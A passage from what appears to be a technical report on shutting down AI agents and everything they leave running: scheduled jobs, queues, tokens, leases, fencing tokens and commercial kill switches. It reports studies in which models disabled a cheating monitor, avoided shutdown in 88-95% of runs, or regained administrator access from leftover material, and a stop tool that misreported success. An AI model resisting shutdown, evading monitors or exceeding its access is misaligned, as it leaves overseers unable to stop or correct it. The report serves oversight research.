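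Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a different approach in which the agent can refuse a stop without penalty, so it gains nothing by preventing one. The designers score each action as though the agent were going to refuse, even if it accepts, and add a small bonus for accepting. Accepting a stop therefore scores slightly higher than refusing it. The agent also considers only the immediate score of each action, which removes the usual reason to protect its future.

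An extension covers other agents that the agent creates. The designers list the actions that create agents that can't be corrected, and give each one a penalty larger than anything the agent could gain from it. If the unchecked price update were on the list, the agent would choose the job with the check and accept the lower normal score. Hudson proves that the extension causes no loss of performance when nobody requests a change. But the proof measures performance by a goal that already includes the penalty, so it doesn't count the one point that the shop's agent gives up.

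The list is the weak part for pending work. Hudson assumes that the designers know which actions belong on it and leaves a full definition to others, but suggests that for now it could contain actions that train a neural network on an uncorrectable goal. That list would miss a crontab line, a webhook or a queued message, because none of these trains a network or creates an agent. To cover them, the list would have to include every way of making something happen later in every system the agent can reach.

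Hudson also tested the basic idea on three language models by describing the goal in their prompts. The models had coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it noticed they planned to cheat. They disabled the monitor 73% of the time on average when the prompt told them they could, and 1% of the time when it gave them the transformed goal. This experiment concerns a model's own shutdown, and none of Hudson's experiments tests what an agent does with the jobs or agents it creates.

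### How far the argument applies to current agents

The mathematics describes an agent that maximises one exact score. Developers don't build language models that way, and nobody gives the shop's agent exact scores, such as 99 and 100, to compare. Soares and colleagues call their shutdown button a toy model for understanding incentives.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the wider case for expecting agents to resist shutdown needs stronger assumptions and more evidence than its supporters have given. An agent may have many goals, and some of them, such as respecting what people want, could outweigh any benefit from staying on. Thorstad considers only whether an agent shuts down when asked and whether it tries to prevent the request, and sets aside the requirement that agents preserve shutdown in systems they create. The objection about multiple goals still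 applies to that requirement, though. An agent that cares even slightly about leaving the shop in good order may add the check without being specially designed to.

Thorstad also reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models were working through a list of maths problems when they learned that continuing would shut them down. Three of them, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. A prompt telling them to comply reduced this to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4, and the most strongly worded version reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to shut down. The results cover only 2025 models and a single task, but they suggest that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance.

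Instructions might work equally well for scheduled jobs. Ash had no instruction to give its scripts an end date or make them check for a stop, and when asked, it could describe the problems they would cause. Its behavior fits an agent with no incentive to make its work stoppable and, equally well, one that simply followed an open-ended request. A clear rule in its instructions should be enough for an agent that was only following the request. An agent with no incentive would need a different remedy, because it would follow the rule only when it had nothing to lose by doing so.

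An experiment could separate them by offering an agent two ways to schedule the same job, one of which checks for a stop but is slower or takes more steps, and counting how often the agent chooses each. The researchers could then instruct the agent to use the version with the check, and make that version slower or add steps to see when the agent stops complying. None of the studies described here ran such a test.

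## How can an operator find all the pending work and confirm that it has stopped?

The shop's owner has to find six items in six systems, then check that each one has stopped. Computer scientists were working on a version of this problem by 1981, when programs on one machine had begun to send work to programs on other machines over a network.

### Orphans in remote procedure calls

A *remote procedure call* lets a program run a procedure on another machine and wait for the result. That machine may call a third, and so on down a chain. If one machine in the chain crashes, those further along keep working for a caller that no longer exists. Nelson's *Remote Procedure Call* (1981) defined an orphan as a remote call with an ancestor on a crashed machine.

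Orphans are a particular problem if the program restarts and repeats its call, because the old and new calls may both change the same data. Nelson wanted to kill the old work before it could interfere with the new call. This clean-up also runs when a program deliberately abandons a call, so it covers stops as well as crashes.

Nelson compared four remedies on a network of eight machines with eleven remote calls in progress. One machine crashes, leaving five orphans.

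| Remedy | How it works | Result in the example | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extermination | The restarted machine tells every machine it had called to kill that work, and they pass the order on | Kills the five orphans | A machine that is down or cut off can't confirm |
| Reincarnation | Every machine kills all the work it is doing for others | Kills the five orphans and five healthy calls | Destroys good work |
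| Gentle reincarnation | Every machine checks with its callers and kills only the work whose caller has gone | Kills only the five orphans | The checking spreads to the whole network |
| Expiration | Every call has a time limit, and its machine kills it when the time runs out | Kills the five orphans after a wait | A short limit kills healthy work, and a long one delays recovery |

Extermination is the most precise of the four remedies, but the recovering machine could wait forever if any machine holding orphans is down. The other three can then take over.

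Reincarnation divides time into numbered *epochs*. A machine that can't complete an extermination declares a new epoch and attaches its number to every message it sends. Any machine that receives a higher number than its own kills the work it is doing for others. Orphans keep running until the new number reaches their machines. In the gentle version, machines check their callers and leave healthy calls running, but in a network of millions of machines, one failure involving three of them could eventually make all the others run this check.

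Expiration needs no messages between machines, because each call arrives with its time limit and passes the same limit to any calls it makes, but the machines' clocks must roughly agree. Nelson uses one interval as both the longest time limit and the gap between checks, so every orphan is guaranteed to be gone only after two intervals plus the largest possible difference between the clocks. With a ten-minute interval and clocks within a second of each other, that is 20 minutes and 1 second. Later systems apply the same idea to permissions, which lapse unless renewed.

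Nelson had built working remote-call systems but had not implemented extermination or expiration. Both methods also assume that every machine runs the same software and carries out commands to kill work. The shop's payment provider has no reason to accept such a command from a customer's harness. Extermination would also miss the nightly price update before 02:00, because it kills running processes and the update is only a line in a file until then.

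### Recording work before handing it over

Extermination depends on each machine keeping a list of the machines it has called, in storage that survives a crash. Nelson requires a machine to add a new entry before it sends the call, because a missing entry can leave an orphan that nobody looks for. Old entries can stay on the list, since at worst they cause an unnecessary check.

An agent's harness can keep a similar *inventory* of the work it hands over, following Joshi's advice to log each call before running it. If the harness scheduled the shop's announcement email and crashed before recording it, the email would be missing from the inventory. If the harness writes the entry first, a crash leaves at worst an entry for an email that was never scheduled.

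Slack returns a scheduled message's identifier only after accepting the message, so the harness has to write the entry in two stages. It records the service, account, action and time before the handover, and adds the identifier afterwards. If an entry has no identifier, the owner can still see which service to search. A SendGrid batch identifier can go into the entry from the start because the harness includes it in the request.

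Nelson's lists named machines rather than individual calls. Recording every call would have located orphans exactly, but it required a write to permanent storage each time. A simple remote call took less than a thousandth of a second, and Nelson thought the added delay was probably unacceptable. An agent often waits seconds for the model's next reply, so its harness has time to record every handover in detail.

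### Tagging the jobs that other jobs create

An inventory of the agent's own tool calls misses work that those calls create indirectly. For example, the shop's price-update script might queue a message for every changed price long after the agent's session has ended. An operator can trace those messages to the agent only if each one carries an *owner tag*, an identifier that passes from the original task to everything it creates.

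Nelson described a similar scheme, in which the first call in a chain receives a unique identifier and all the work that follows inherits it. After a crash, the recovering machine broadcasts the identifiers of its abandoned calls, and every other machine kills any work that carries one.

Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, propose giving each of an AI agent's actions a stable identifier of this kind that also appears in the operating system's records, so that an operator can trace a process back to the decision that started it. Neither Linux nor Windows does this automatically. Every program that creates more work has to copy the identifier to that work, or the operator can't use it to trace the work back to the decision.

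Some systems, such as cron, have no place for a tag. But if the agent has its own account on the machine, every job in that account's cron table and every process running under that account is the agent's. On Linux, a new process also automatically joins its parent's *control group*. It stays in that group even if it moves to a new session, so an operator can use the group to find background programs that a signal to a process group would miss. But a script started by cron belongs to cron's control group, even if the agent wrote it.

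### Keeping the inventory out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit the inventory could delete an entry by mistake or to hide a job. Sharma and Shah recommend *append-only* records, which a program can add to but can't change or remove, and which reveal any tampering. They would also block actions with side effects while the recording system is down.

Protected storage doesn't help if the agent can act without going through the harness. Sharma and Shah therefore want the operating system and the network to block every other route. In the shop, the machine running the agent's commands could reach the email service only through a gateway that records each request.

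Pending work is hardest to find when the agent has a tool that can run any command. A harness may record that the agent ran `setup.sh` without recording that the script added two cron jobs and started a background process. A list of the agent Ash's commands would have shown how it started its two endless scripts, but not that they were still running. An operator has to check the machine itself to find such jobs.

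### Searching each system afterwards

Many schedulers and queues can list the work they hold, so an owner without an inventory can search them one by one. A search shows the current state, including jobs that nobody recorded, but only in the systems the owner thinks to check.

| Case | Inventory | Search |
|---|---|---|
| A Slack message scheduled from an account the owner has forgotten | Finds it | Misses it |
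| A cron job added by a script | Misses it, unless the script records it | Finds it, but may not show who added it |
| A refund request with no reply | Shows that the harness was about to send it | Finds nothing on the shop's machines; the provider's records may show it |
| A job that has already run | May still list it as pending | Correctly leaves it out |
| A job created just after the search | Finds it, if it went through the harness | Misses it |

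An owner who has both an inventory and search results should compare them. If the inventory lists one cron job and the search finds two, the extra one may be the owner's backup job or something the agent's script added, and the owner has to read the command to find out. If the inventory lists a job that the search doesn't find, the job may have finished, somebody may have deleted it, or the owner may be looking in the wrong account.

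### Lu's coordinated shutdown

The most detailed recent design is for laboratories that test AI agents, where an agent under test may find a way out of its environment. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes a *shutdown controller*, a program outside the agents' reach that uses an inventory to stop everything they have started. Lu, who works at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, published the design in November 2026, after incidents that included the July attack on Hugging Face. The procedure has six steps:

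1. While the agents work, the test environment records everything they start or delegate, including scheduled tasks and the permissions those tasks use.
2. When a condition for stopping is met, the controller uses the records to identify the related work.
3. Before stopping an agent, the controller disables any job that would start when the agent's signal disappears. If the agent runs a service that has to continue, a trusted replacement takes over.
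4. The controller cancels running and waiting tasks, disables schedules and revokes access. This includes agents that help with the testing as well as the agent under test.
5. It disables saved instructions and changed settings that could restart the work. If another program has already acted on them, that program's work may have to stop too.
6. A separate program, the *independent verifier*, checks for running processes, waiting tasks and remaining access.

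People then decide whether testing can resume. Before it does, they check the configuration and review any saved state that the agents will reuse. In the incident at OpenAI, agents used leftover material to regain administrator access, which shows why the fifth step matters.

### Why the verifier has to be separate

In the test by Li and colleagues, Claude Code's stop tool reported success while the process kept running. The software that carries out a shutdown could also wrongly report success, so Lu protects the verifier's criteria and records from that software as well as from the agents. The verifier records what it checked, the evidence and anything unresolved.

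Checking can be much easier than understanding the agent's work, because a verifier can find out whether a process is still running without knowing why the agent started it. But the verifier needs the right evidence, and in the shop several obvious signs would mislead it.

| Item | Misleading sign | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refund request | The harness lists the call as cancelled | The payment provider's records |
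| 400 customer messages | The queue looks empty | No worker is running, and the queue has no hidden messages or dead letters |
| Announcement email | The agent's session has ended | The email service lists the email as cancelled |
| Price update | The cron line has gone from one table | No account's table contains it, and the script isn't running |
| New-order webhook | The harness is off | The sales platform lists the subscription as disabled, and no accepted orders are waiting |
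| Invoice reminder | No workflow worker is running | The engine lists the workflow as closed, and none of its steps is still running |

If the verifier checked only the places listed in the controller's inventory, it would miss whatever the inventory missed. So it also has to run its own search, including in systems where the inventory shows nothing.

### Costs and limits of the design

Lu acknowledges that coordinated shutdown depends on reliable records and on services that support cancelling work and revoking access. If the records are incomplete, the controller may have to interrupt unrelated tasks to be sure of stopping the right ones. In the shop, this could mean killing every queue worker and delaying customers' order confirmations.

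Verification takes time and may require extra tests or human review, so in an emergency Lu would stop the agents first and check afterwards. A successful check covers only the conditions the verifier examined, and any change to the relevant configuration requires a new check. The controller can stop only what the laboratory still controls. If an agent has already changed another organisation's system, the shutdown may not undo the change.

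Lu presents these as design patterns and reports no test of them. They would also be harder to apply in a shop than in a laboratory. A laboratory can build a closed environment and put its own controls at the boundary, but the shop's agent has to use outside payment, sales and email services to do its job.

### Termination rules for agent operating systems

Sharma and Shah's proposal, published in June 2026, would make shutdown a standard part of the software that runs agents. Their proposed *agent operating system* is a control layer above an ordinary operating system such as Linux. It gives each agent an identity that can outlive any one process, and tracks the agent's permissions.

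This changes what it means for an agent to end. When an ordinary program exits, the operating system closes its files and frees its memory. When an agent exits, it may also have unanswered tool calls and access tokens that it has delegated to others. Sharma and Shah suggest fixed rules for cleaning these up:

- Cancel tool requests that are under way.
- Revoke the agent's tokens.
- Close its sessions.
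- Write a final record that closes its log.

If the system can't cancel a tool call, it should record either actions that would compensate for the call's effect or a limited plan for dealing with it. For the shop's refund, the log would then end with an instruction to check the payment provider's records, instead of only stating that the agent had ended.

The rules are given as examples, and none mentions scheduled or queued work. Applied literally, they could cover the refund request but not the cron line. Sharma and Shah also leave open how revoking one agent's permissions should affect other agents it has passed work to.

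The proposed system has not been built or tested. The four proposed test scenarios cover heavy tool use, cooperation between agents, attacks through malicious inputs, and the reconstruction of past incidents. None of these scenarios would measure what is still running after an agent terminates.

### Idle workers and travelling messages

A verifier that checks systems one after another can miss work that moves between them during the check. For example, it might find a worker idle, then find the queue empty because the worker has just taken the last message. Both observations were correct at the time, but the work isn't finished.

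Computer scientists call this problem *distributed termination detection*. Termination detection establishes whether a group of programs has run out of work, but it doesn't stop anything. According to *A taxonomy of distributed termination detection algorithms* (Matocha and Camp, 1998), two groups of researchers introduced the problem independently in 1980.

In the usual model, each program is either active or idle. Only an active program can send a message to another, and an idle program becomes active only when it receives one. The work has therefore ended when every program is idle and no message is in transit. An operator can't confirm this by checking the programs alone, because a message in transit will activate the program that receives it.

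One way to check for messages in transit is to have each program count the messages it sends and receives. The total sent equals the total received when no messages are in transit. Comparing the totals is not simple, because the programs share no clock and the checker has to read their counters one at a time.

### How one count can mislead

Suppose the shop has three workers, for orders, invoices and email. Each one reports its counters only when it is idle. The email worker has sent the orders worker a message that a customer's address doesn't work, and the message has not arrived when the checker starts.

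1. The checker visits the orders worker, which is idle and has sent 0 messages and received 0.
2. The email worker's message arrives. The orders worker wakes, sends one message to the invoice worker and another to the email worker, and goes idle again.
3. The invoice worker receives its message and deals with it. The checker then visits it and records 0 sent and 1 received.
4. The checker visits the email worker, which is idle and has sent 1 and received 0. The message from the orders worker has not reached it yet.

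A message is still on its way to the email worker, but the checker's totals match at 1 sent and 1 received, and every worker was idle when the checker visited it. The true totals are 3 sent and 2 received. The checker visited the orders worker before that worker sent its two messages, so it counted neither as sent but counted one as received.

### Mattern's two-pass test

The computer scientist Friedemann Mattern found a way to avoid this error. The checker makes two passes and compares the first pass's count of messages received with the second pass's count of messages sent. *A Survey of Parallel A\** (2017) describes this as a common method for programs that search for the best route on many processors at once. Such a program can't stop just because every processor has run out of routes to try, since a message still in transit might lead to a better route.

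By the time of the second pass in the shop, the email worker has received and dealt with its message.

| Worker | Sent, pass 1 | Received, pass 1 | Sent, pass 2 | Received, pass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Invoices | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Email | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1** | **1** | **3** | **3** |

The first pass counted 1 message received and the second counted 3 sent, so the test fails. The checker makes a third pass and again finds 3 sent, which equals the 3 received in the second pass, so the work has ended. It had already ended by the close of the second pass, but that pass's matching totals of 3 sent and 3 received weren't enough to prove it. The first pass's totals had also matched, at 1 and 1, without proving that the work had ended.

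The test works because the counters never go down and no program can receive a message before another sends it. For any moment between the two passes, this gives:

received in pass 1 ≤ received by that moment ≤ sent by that moment ≤ sent in pass 2

If the numbers at the two ends are equal, all four are equal. The programs had then received every message sent by that moment, so no message was still travelling. No program had received anything since its visit in the first pass, so no program had woken up. Since every program was idle and no message was travelling, no program can start again.

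### Other ways to detect the end

The checker may need many passes, which is inefficient. Matocha and Camp describe two alternatives. In the first, a program that wakes another can't report itself idle until the other has done so. In the second, the group starts with one unit of *credit*. Each message carries part of the sender's share, and a program that goes idle passes its share to an active one. The work has ended when one program holds the whole unit and becomes idle.

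These methods need extra care when programs can crash, because a killed worker's counters may be lost. In *A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra's Termination Detection Algorithm*, Fokkink, Karlos and Tatman (2026) address this by keeping separate counts for each pair of programs, so that the surviving programs can discard messages to and from a dead one. They tested an earlier version on simulated networks of up to 144 machines. A later automated check of the design found a subtle bug, which they fixed.

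Their method also relies on a *perfect failure detector*, which eventually detects every crash and never reports a slow program as crashed. Such a detector is possible if message delays and processing times have known limits. An owner who kills a worker on the shop's own machine can confirm in the process table that it has stopped, but can't tell whether a payment provider that isn't responding has crashed or is just slow.

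### Timers, retries and outside services

The shop breaks several assumptions behind these tests. For example, a timer can wake a program without a message from another program. At 14:30 on Monday, every worker could be idle and every count could match, yet the invoice reminder would still go out on Thursday. To cover timers, the checker has to treat each one as a message that has been sent but not yet received. A nightly cron job then correctly keeps the test from passing until somebody deletes it.

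Retries can make the totals misleading because a queue can deliver the same message twice. Suppose the agent sends two messages, and one arrives twice while the other is still in transit. The counters will show 2 sent and 2 received on this pass and the next, so even with Mattern's test, an operator would wrongly conclude that the work had finished. Matching sent and received messages by identifier reveals the missing one.

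A delivery also doesn't prove that the worker finished. In the earlier Amazon SQS example, the killed worker's message stayed hidden for almost five minutes, and a checker that treated delivery as completion would find no pending work during that time. The checker should count a message as finished only when the worker acknowledges it or an operator deletes it. Otherwise it has to wait longer than the queue's timeout and check again, as Nelson's machines wait for expiration. Five minutes would be enough in that example, but not for Stripe, which could retry a webhook for up to three days.

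The test fails when outside services are involved, because the payment provider doesn't share its counters with the shop and customers aren't part of the group of programs being counted. A new order can wake the agent at any time, no matter how many passes have succeeded, so the owner has to block new runs before the count begins. If the payment provider's records show no refund, the provider may have rejected the request, never received it or not processed it yet. The inventory should therefore list the refund as unknown until the provider can confirm what happened.

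## Can a stop withdraw permission instead of cancelling jobs?

The owner has to find a job before cancelling it, but withdrawing permission can also stop jobs that nobody has found. When the price-update script starts at 02:00, it has to log in to the sales platform before it can change a price. If the platform no longer accepts the script's key, the update fails, even if the owner never knew the script existed.

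The job stays in place. Cron will start the script every night, and the script will fail each time until somebody deletes the line. If the owner restores the key a week later without deleting the line, the prices will change that night.

Everything depends on which credential the job uses, and it may not be the agent's.

### Whose credential the job uses

The agent could have set up the price update to log in as itself, as the owner or through a separate service account.

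| The script logs in as | Effect of revoking the agent's access | What would stop the script | What else that could break |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | The script fails | Revoking the agent's access | The agent's other jobs |
| The owner | None | Revoking the owner's key | The owner's own tools that use the same key |
| A service account | None | Disabling the service account | Other software that shares the account |

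Revocation works best if the agent has its own account and every job it creates logs in with that account. In the shop, the queue and workflow workers use their own credentials instead, and the price update runs under the owner's account. The payment provider and the email service may already have accepted the refund and the announcement, and a service that checks a key when it accepts a request may not check it again later. Of the six items, only the new-order webhook leads to work that clearly needs the agent's credentials.

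### What happens to a person's jobs when they leave

Companies face the same problem when a departing employee leaves scheduled jobs behind. GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running jobs automatically, links each scheduled job to a user, called its *actor*. According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, removing that user from the organisation that owns the project does not stop the job. But at companies that manage their employees' GitHub accounts centrally, the job won't run once the company has suspended or deleted the actor's account.

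The actor can also change. A colleague becomes the actor by changing the project's default branch, which is the version of the code that scheduled jobs run from. If the owner later suspended the agent's GitHub account, that would not stop a job the agent had written.

Power Automate, Microsoft's tool for automating office tasks, has the opposite problem. Its automations, called *flows*, can fail after their owner leaves if they use connections tied to that person's account, according to Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization*. Each step runs under a connection somebody authorised, and Collab365's *Shared Power Automate flows can still die* points out that adding a co-owner does not move those connections. If the steps use different people's connections, a flow could complete the first two steps and fail at the third.

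Microsoft treats these failures as a fault to repair. It gives administrators a script that lists flows with no valid owner, and its *Change owner of a solution flow* explains how to move a flow to a service account so that it keeps running after its owner leaves. Buildkite, which runs automated software builds, went further and stopped requiring schedules to have a user. According to its *Schedules no longer need a user*, on 30 January 2020 the company would remove users from any schedules that still had them.

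These changes keep useful jobs running when staff leave, but disabling the creator's account no longer stops the job. If a company moves its agents' jobs to a shared service account for the same reason, it can no longer stop those jobs by revoking an agent's access.

### Why revocation can lag

Even when a job uses the right credential, revoking it may not take effect at once. There are several reasons.

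**Tokens can stay valid after an agent is stopped.** After logging in, a program usually receives a *token*, a piece of data that it sends with each request. Many services check only that the token is genuine and hasn't expired, without contacting the system that issued it. Okta, which sells login management to companies, says that administrators can stop an agent from getting new tokens by disabling the agent's record, its linked application and the server that authorises it. Existing tokens stay valid until they expire unless an administrator revokes them too. GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle* calls its revoke command a "permanent kill switch", but its status table lists a revoked agent's existing tokens as valid until expiry.

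**Cached decisions.** A service may ask the issuer whether a token is valid and then reuse the answer for a few minutes to save time. During those minutes, it will accept the token even if somebody has revoked it.

Some systems check a credential only when a connection opens. A script that logged in to a database at 13:50 may be able to keep using that connection after the owner revokes the password at 14:00.

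A program can create a web link in advance, with a signature and an expiry time, that lets anyone who has it upload or download a file. If the storage service checks only the signature and expiry time, the link keeps working until it expires.

An agent may use its token to obtain another token for a helper agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes revocation across such chains of agents as largely unsolved. Some tokens let their holder create a more limited copy without contacting the issuer, so the issuer has no list of copies to revoke. One possible remedy is OpenID Provider Commands, a new protocol that lets a company's login system order another service to end a user's session.

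*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that has queued a message and made a reservation with an outside provider. The controller then receives a response that cancellation succeeded, revokes the task's token and sees the task's process exit. A remote worker can still take the message and turn the reservation into a purchase, because neither step checks the revoked token.

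An owner can also revoke access in the wrong place. Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection* warns that removing a user from a company's login system does not revoke the connections that user made to Elastic's software. An administrator has to revoke them separately.

### How long a lease lets work continue

A *lease* is a permission that expires at a set time unless its holder renews it. It avoids some of these problems because it needs no revocation order. To stop the agent, the owner tells the issuer to refuse renewals. Every copy of the permission then expires, including copies that nobody knows about.

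Some work can still happen for a limited time after renewals stop. Let L be the length of the lease, e the largest difference between the clocks involved, and D the longest time an accepted action takes to have its effect. Time zero is the moment renewals stop.

1. The issuer granted the last lease no later than time 0, so it expires by time L on the issuer's clock.
2. The service that checks the lease may have a clock that is behind by up to e, so it may accept an action as late as L + e.
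3. That action has its effect within D.

This gives:

last effect ≤ L + e + D

If a lease lasts five minutes, clocks agree to within one second and actions take at most 30 seconds, the owner can be sure that the last effect will come no later than 5 minutes 31 seconds after the issuer stops renewing the lease.

The wait for a lease to expire after a stop is often shorter than the full lease term. If the holder renews a five-minute lease every two and a half minutes, the lease has between two and a half and five minutes left when the stop arrives.

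Suppose the email service had checked such a lease before sending each of the 400 customer messages. At 20 a minute, about 100 would still have gone out before the lease expired, and the other 300 would have failed. Purging the queue at 14:00 would have stopped more of them, but the lease would have worked even if the owner had forgotten about the queue.

The limit holds only if the service checks the lease before accepting each action. If it reuses each positive answer for one minute, it may accept an action up to a minute after the lease has expired, and the limit rises to 6 minutes 31 seconds. D is the hardest of the three to guarantee. If the email service accepts the announcement at 14:03 and sends it at 17:00, D is almost three hours, and the lease has no effect on it.

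### The price of a short lease

A shorter lease ends a stopped agent's permissions sooner but requires more renewals. An agent with a five-minute lease has to renew it at least 12 times an hour, so 1,000 agents would make at least 12,000 requests an hour. If the issuer breaks down for six minutes, all of them lose their permissions and healthy work fails. With a 24-hour lease, the outage would affect few agents, but a stopped agent's jobs could continue for a day. Gemini Enterprise's credentials expire after 14 days, so jobs could continue even longer.

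The alternative to short-lived tokens is to check with the issuer on every request. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) compares the two approaches for a group of agents that book travel. Checking with the issuer adds a network call to each transaction, while agents using five-minute tokens have to pause to refresh them. The paper describes the network call as acceptable in most cases because it allows tokens to be revoked at short notice.

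Time limits also do little against a fast agent. An agent that issues one refund a second could issue 300 in five minutes. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* therefore suggests limiting the number of times a credential can be used. If a credential allows only ten refunds, the agent can't use it to issue more than ten, however late the revocation arrives.

For work that waits for days, such as the invoice reminder, something would have to keep renewing a five-minute lease from Monday until Thursday. Instead, the reminder could request a new lease when it starts, and the issuer could refuse if the owner had stopped the agent. The issuer's record of the stop would then prevent the reminder, and the lease would only limit what happens after the issuer grants it. The issuer therefore also needs a record of which agent the reminder belongs to.

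### Fencing tokens

A program can check its lease, find it valid and then freeze, for example because its machine goes to sleep. When it wakes, it may carry on with an action it no longer has permission to take. The action succeeds unless the service receiving it also checks the lease.

A *fencing token* prevents this. It is a number that increases each time the issuer grants permission, and the holder sends it with every action. The service remembers the highest number it has received and rejects anything lower:

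1. At 13:59, a worker receives permission number 33 to change prices, then freezes.
2. At 14:00, the owner stops the agent, and the stop sends number 34 to the price database.
3. At 14:10, the worker wakes and sends its change with number 33. The database rejects it.

The second step is complete only when the stop itself has delivered the new number to every service. If the stop raised the number only at the issuer, the database would still have 33 as its highest number and would accept the change. Normally the next holder soon arrives with a higher number, but after a stop there may be no next holder.

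Zhu and Wang tested this difference in a small simulation. Their design gives each source of authority a numbered period, like the epochs in Nelson's reincarnation. A *cut* ends the period at the issuer, and a *fence* makes each service reject work from that period.

| What the stop did | Runs | Scheduled action that arrived late |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task only | 2 | Accepted |
| Made the cut only | 1 | Accepted |
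| Made the cut and installed the fence | 2 | Rejected |

The fence also rejected the action in a run with a restart and in a run where an old process came back. The test used no real outside services. Because it included so few scripted runs, it mainly confirms that the design behaves as intended.

The design also covers shared workers, such as queue workers that send both the shop's order confirmations and the agent's messages. Zhu and Wang's rules let shared work continue only if it has a separate, valid source of permission and explicitly switches to it. If an outside service offers no way to query it, fence it or wait for an expiry or final receipt, the system must report the result as indeterminate and can't change that to success just because time has passed.

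### Checking for a stop just before each effect

The owner can put a *gate* in front of the agent's credentials instead of withdrawing them. The gate checks before each action whether the agent may still act, so the owner can stop the agent by changing only one setting.

The gate can sit between the agent and its tools. Brooker (2026) describes such a gate in Amazon's AgentCore, with a rule that lets an agent issue refunds of less than 500. If an administrator withdrew the rule to stop the agent, the gate would refuse the next refund. PolicyLayer, which sells a similar gate, switches an agent off by applying a policy that denies everything. The company says this takes effect at the next tool call but can't stop calls already forwarded to a server. A cron script that contacts the sales platform directly bypasses the gate.

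A stop can also arrive after the permission check but before the action takes effect. If the gate approves a refund at 13:59:59 and the provider records it at 14:00:01, a stop at 14:00:00 is too late for the gate to block the refund. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proposes moving the check to the service that makes the change. That service would check the permission and record the effect in one indivisible step, so nothing could change in between.

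Withdrawing permission is harder when one company grants it and another makes the change. The system granting permission can issue a reservation that covers one specific change, works once and expires. The service uses up the reservation when it makes the change. A reservation is effectively a narrow lease, so a stop that arrives after it was issued may not take effect until the reservation expires.

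Santos-Grueiro tested the idea on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, using OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Fable and Sonnet. The agents' task was to fix bugs and publish the result, but their permission to publish to the live system was withdrawn before they published. An ordinary service that checked only whether the files had changed accepted all twelve forbidden releases, while the protected service accepted none. In eleven of twelve cases where the protected service refused without prior notice, the agents published to a test system for which they had separate permission. They were following their instructions, which named that fallback, but an owner who wants all activity to end has to withdraw every permission, not only the most dangerous one.

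In a second test, with the agent toolkit LangChain, the gate blocked 28 changes that the unmodified toolkit had made without permission. The model did not run between the withdrawal of permission and the action, so a better-behaved model would not have prevented them.

The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that takes about 50 milliseconds, so speed is not a reason to avoid it. The shop can add such a check to its own price database, where it would also block the cron script, but it can't add one to the payment provider's system.

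### Holding effects back

A *holding area* holds each outgoing effect for a set time before releasing it. Gmail's "Undo" option holds sent emails this way for up to 30 seconds. If the shop had held every refund for ten minutes, the request from 13:59:58 would have stayed on the shop's own server until 14:09:58, and a stop at 14:00 could have deleted it.

A gate at the shop can't recall a refund request after letting it through. If the request then waits in a holding area, it can still be cancelled during the delay because the payment provider hasn't received it. A gate at the exit of the holding area can also check for a stop just before each release, so held requests aren't sent after a stop even if the owner forgets to clear them.

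The holding area delays every effect, including those nobody wants to stop. A ten-minute delay hardly matters for a marketing email, but a customer waiting for a login code would give up. The agent may also need a result before it can continue. If it asks the payment provider for a refund number and the request is still in the holding area, the harness has to make the agent wait or tell it that the refund is pending.

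The delay has to match how long somebody will take to notice a problem. If the owner usually takes an hour to notice a mistake by the agent, a ten-minute delay will stop only the last ten minutes of work, which is 200 messages at 20 a minute.

AgentValet's *Suspend all agents* describes a switch that suspends every agent on the account and causes all pending requests for a person's approval to expire. This prevents anyone from releasing an action by approving it after the stop, but it doesn't cover actions that needed no approval.

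### What commercial kill switches cut off

Several companies now sell a kill switch for agents. Fortune (2026) reported that at a ServiceNow event in May 2026, an executive pressed one button and the software revoked a misbehaving agent's permissions and traced its actions across every system it had touched. The demonstration was staged with a simulated attack, so it doesn't show what would happen to work the agent had already handed over.

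MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, claims in *How to see every AI agent in your enterprise* that enforcement by its Agent Kill Switch reaches "the credential and identity layer". It says an operator can choose a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish, or a hard stop, which cuts traffic instantly. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* repeats the company's claim that the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. MuleSoft's launch announcement also claims that the switch makes automated retries "completely inert".

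The product's manual, MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describes a narrower switch that blocks an agent's identity at a *model proxy*, a gateway between the agent and a language model. An administrator has to apply the policy to each proxy, and it works only on gateways that the customer manages. A person reviews the warnings and decides whether to quarantine the agent.

Cutting an agent off from its model stops it from choosing new actions, much as ending its loop does. In the shop, the agent would make no new decisions when the next order arrived. But the other five items need no further call to a model, and nothing in the manual indicates that the switch would affect them. The claim about retries may well be true of those that pass through the proxies, but it can't be true of a payment provider retrying a request on its own servers.

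ServiceNow uses the name "kill switch" for more than one control. Its *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a feature that checks once a day for triggers that keep starting an agent on the same records. By default, it acts only when at least 25 records have each set off the agent five times a day for three days in a row, a minimum of 375 runs. Even then, it only sends warnings unless an administrator has set it to disable the trigger. The feature protects customers from surprise bills and isn't designed for emergencies.

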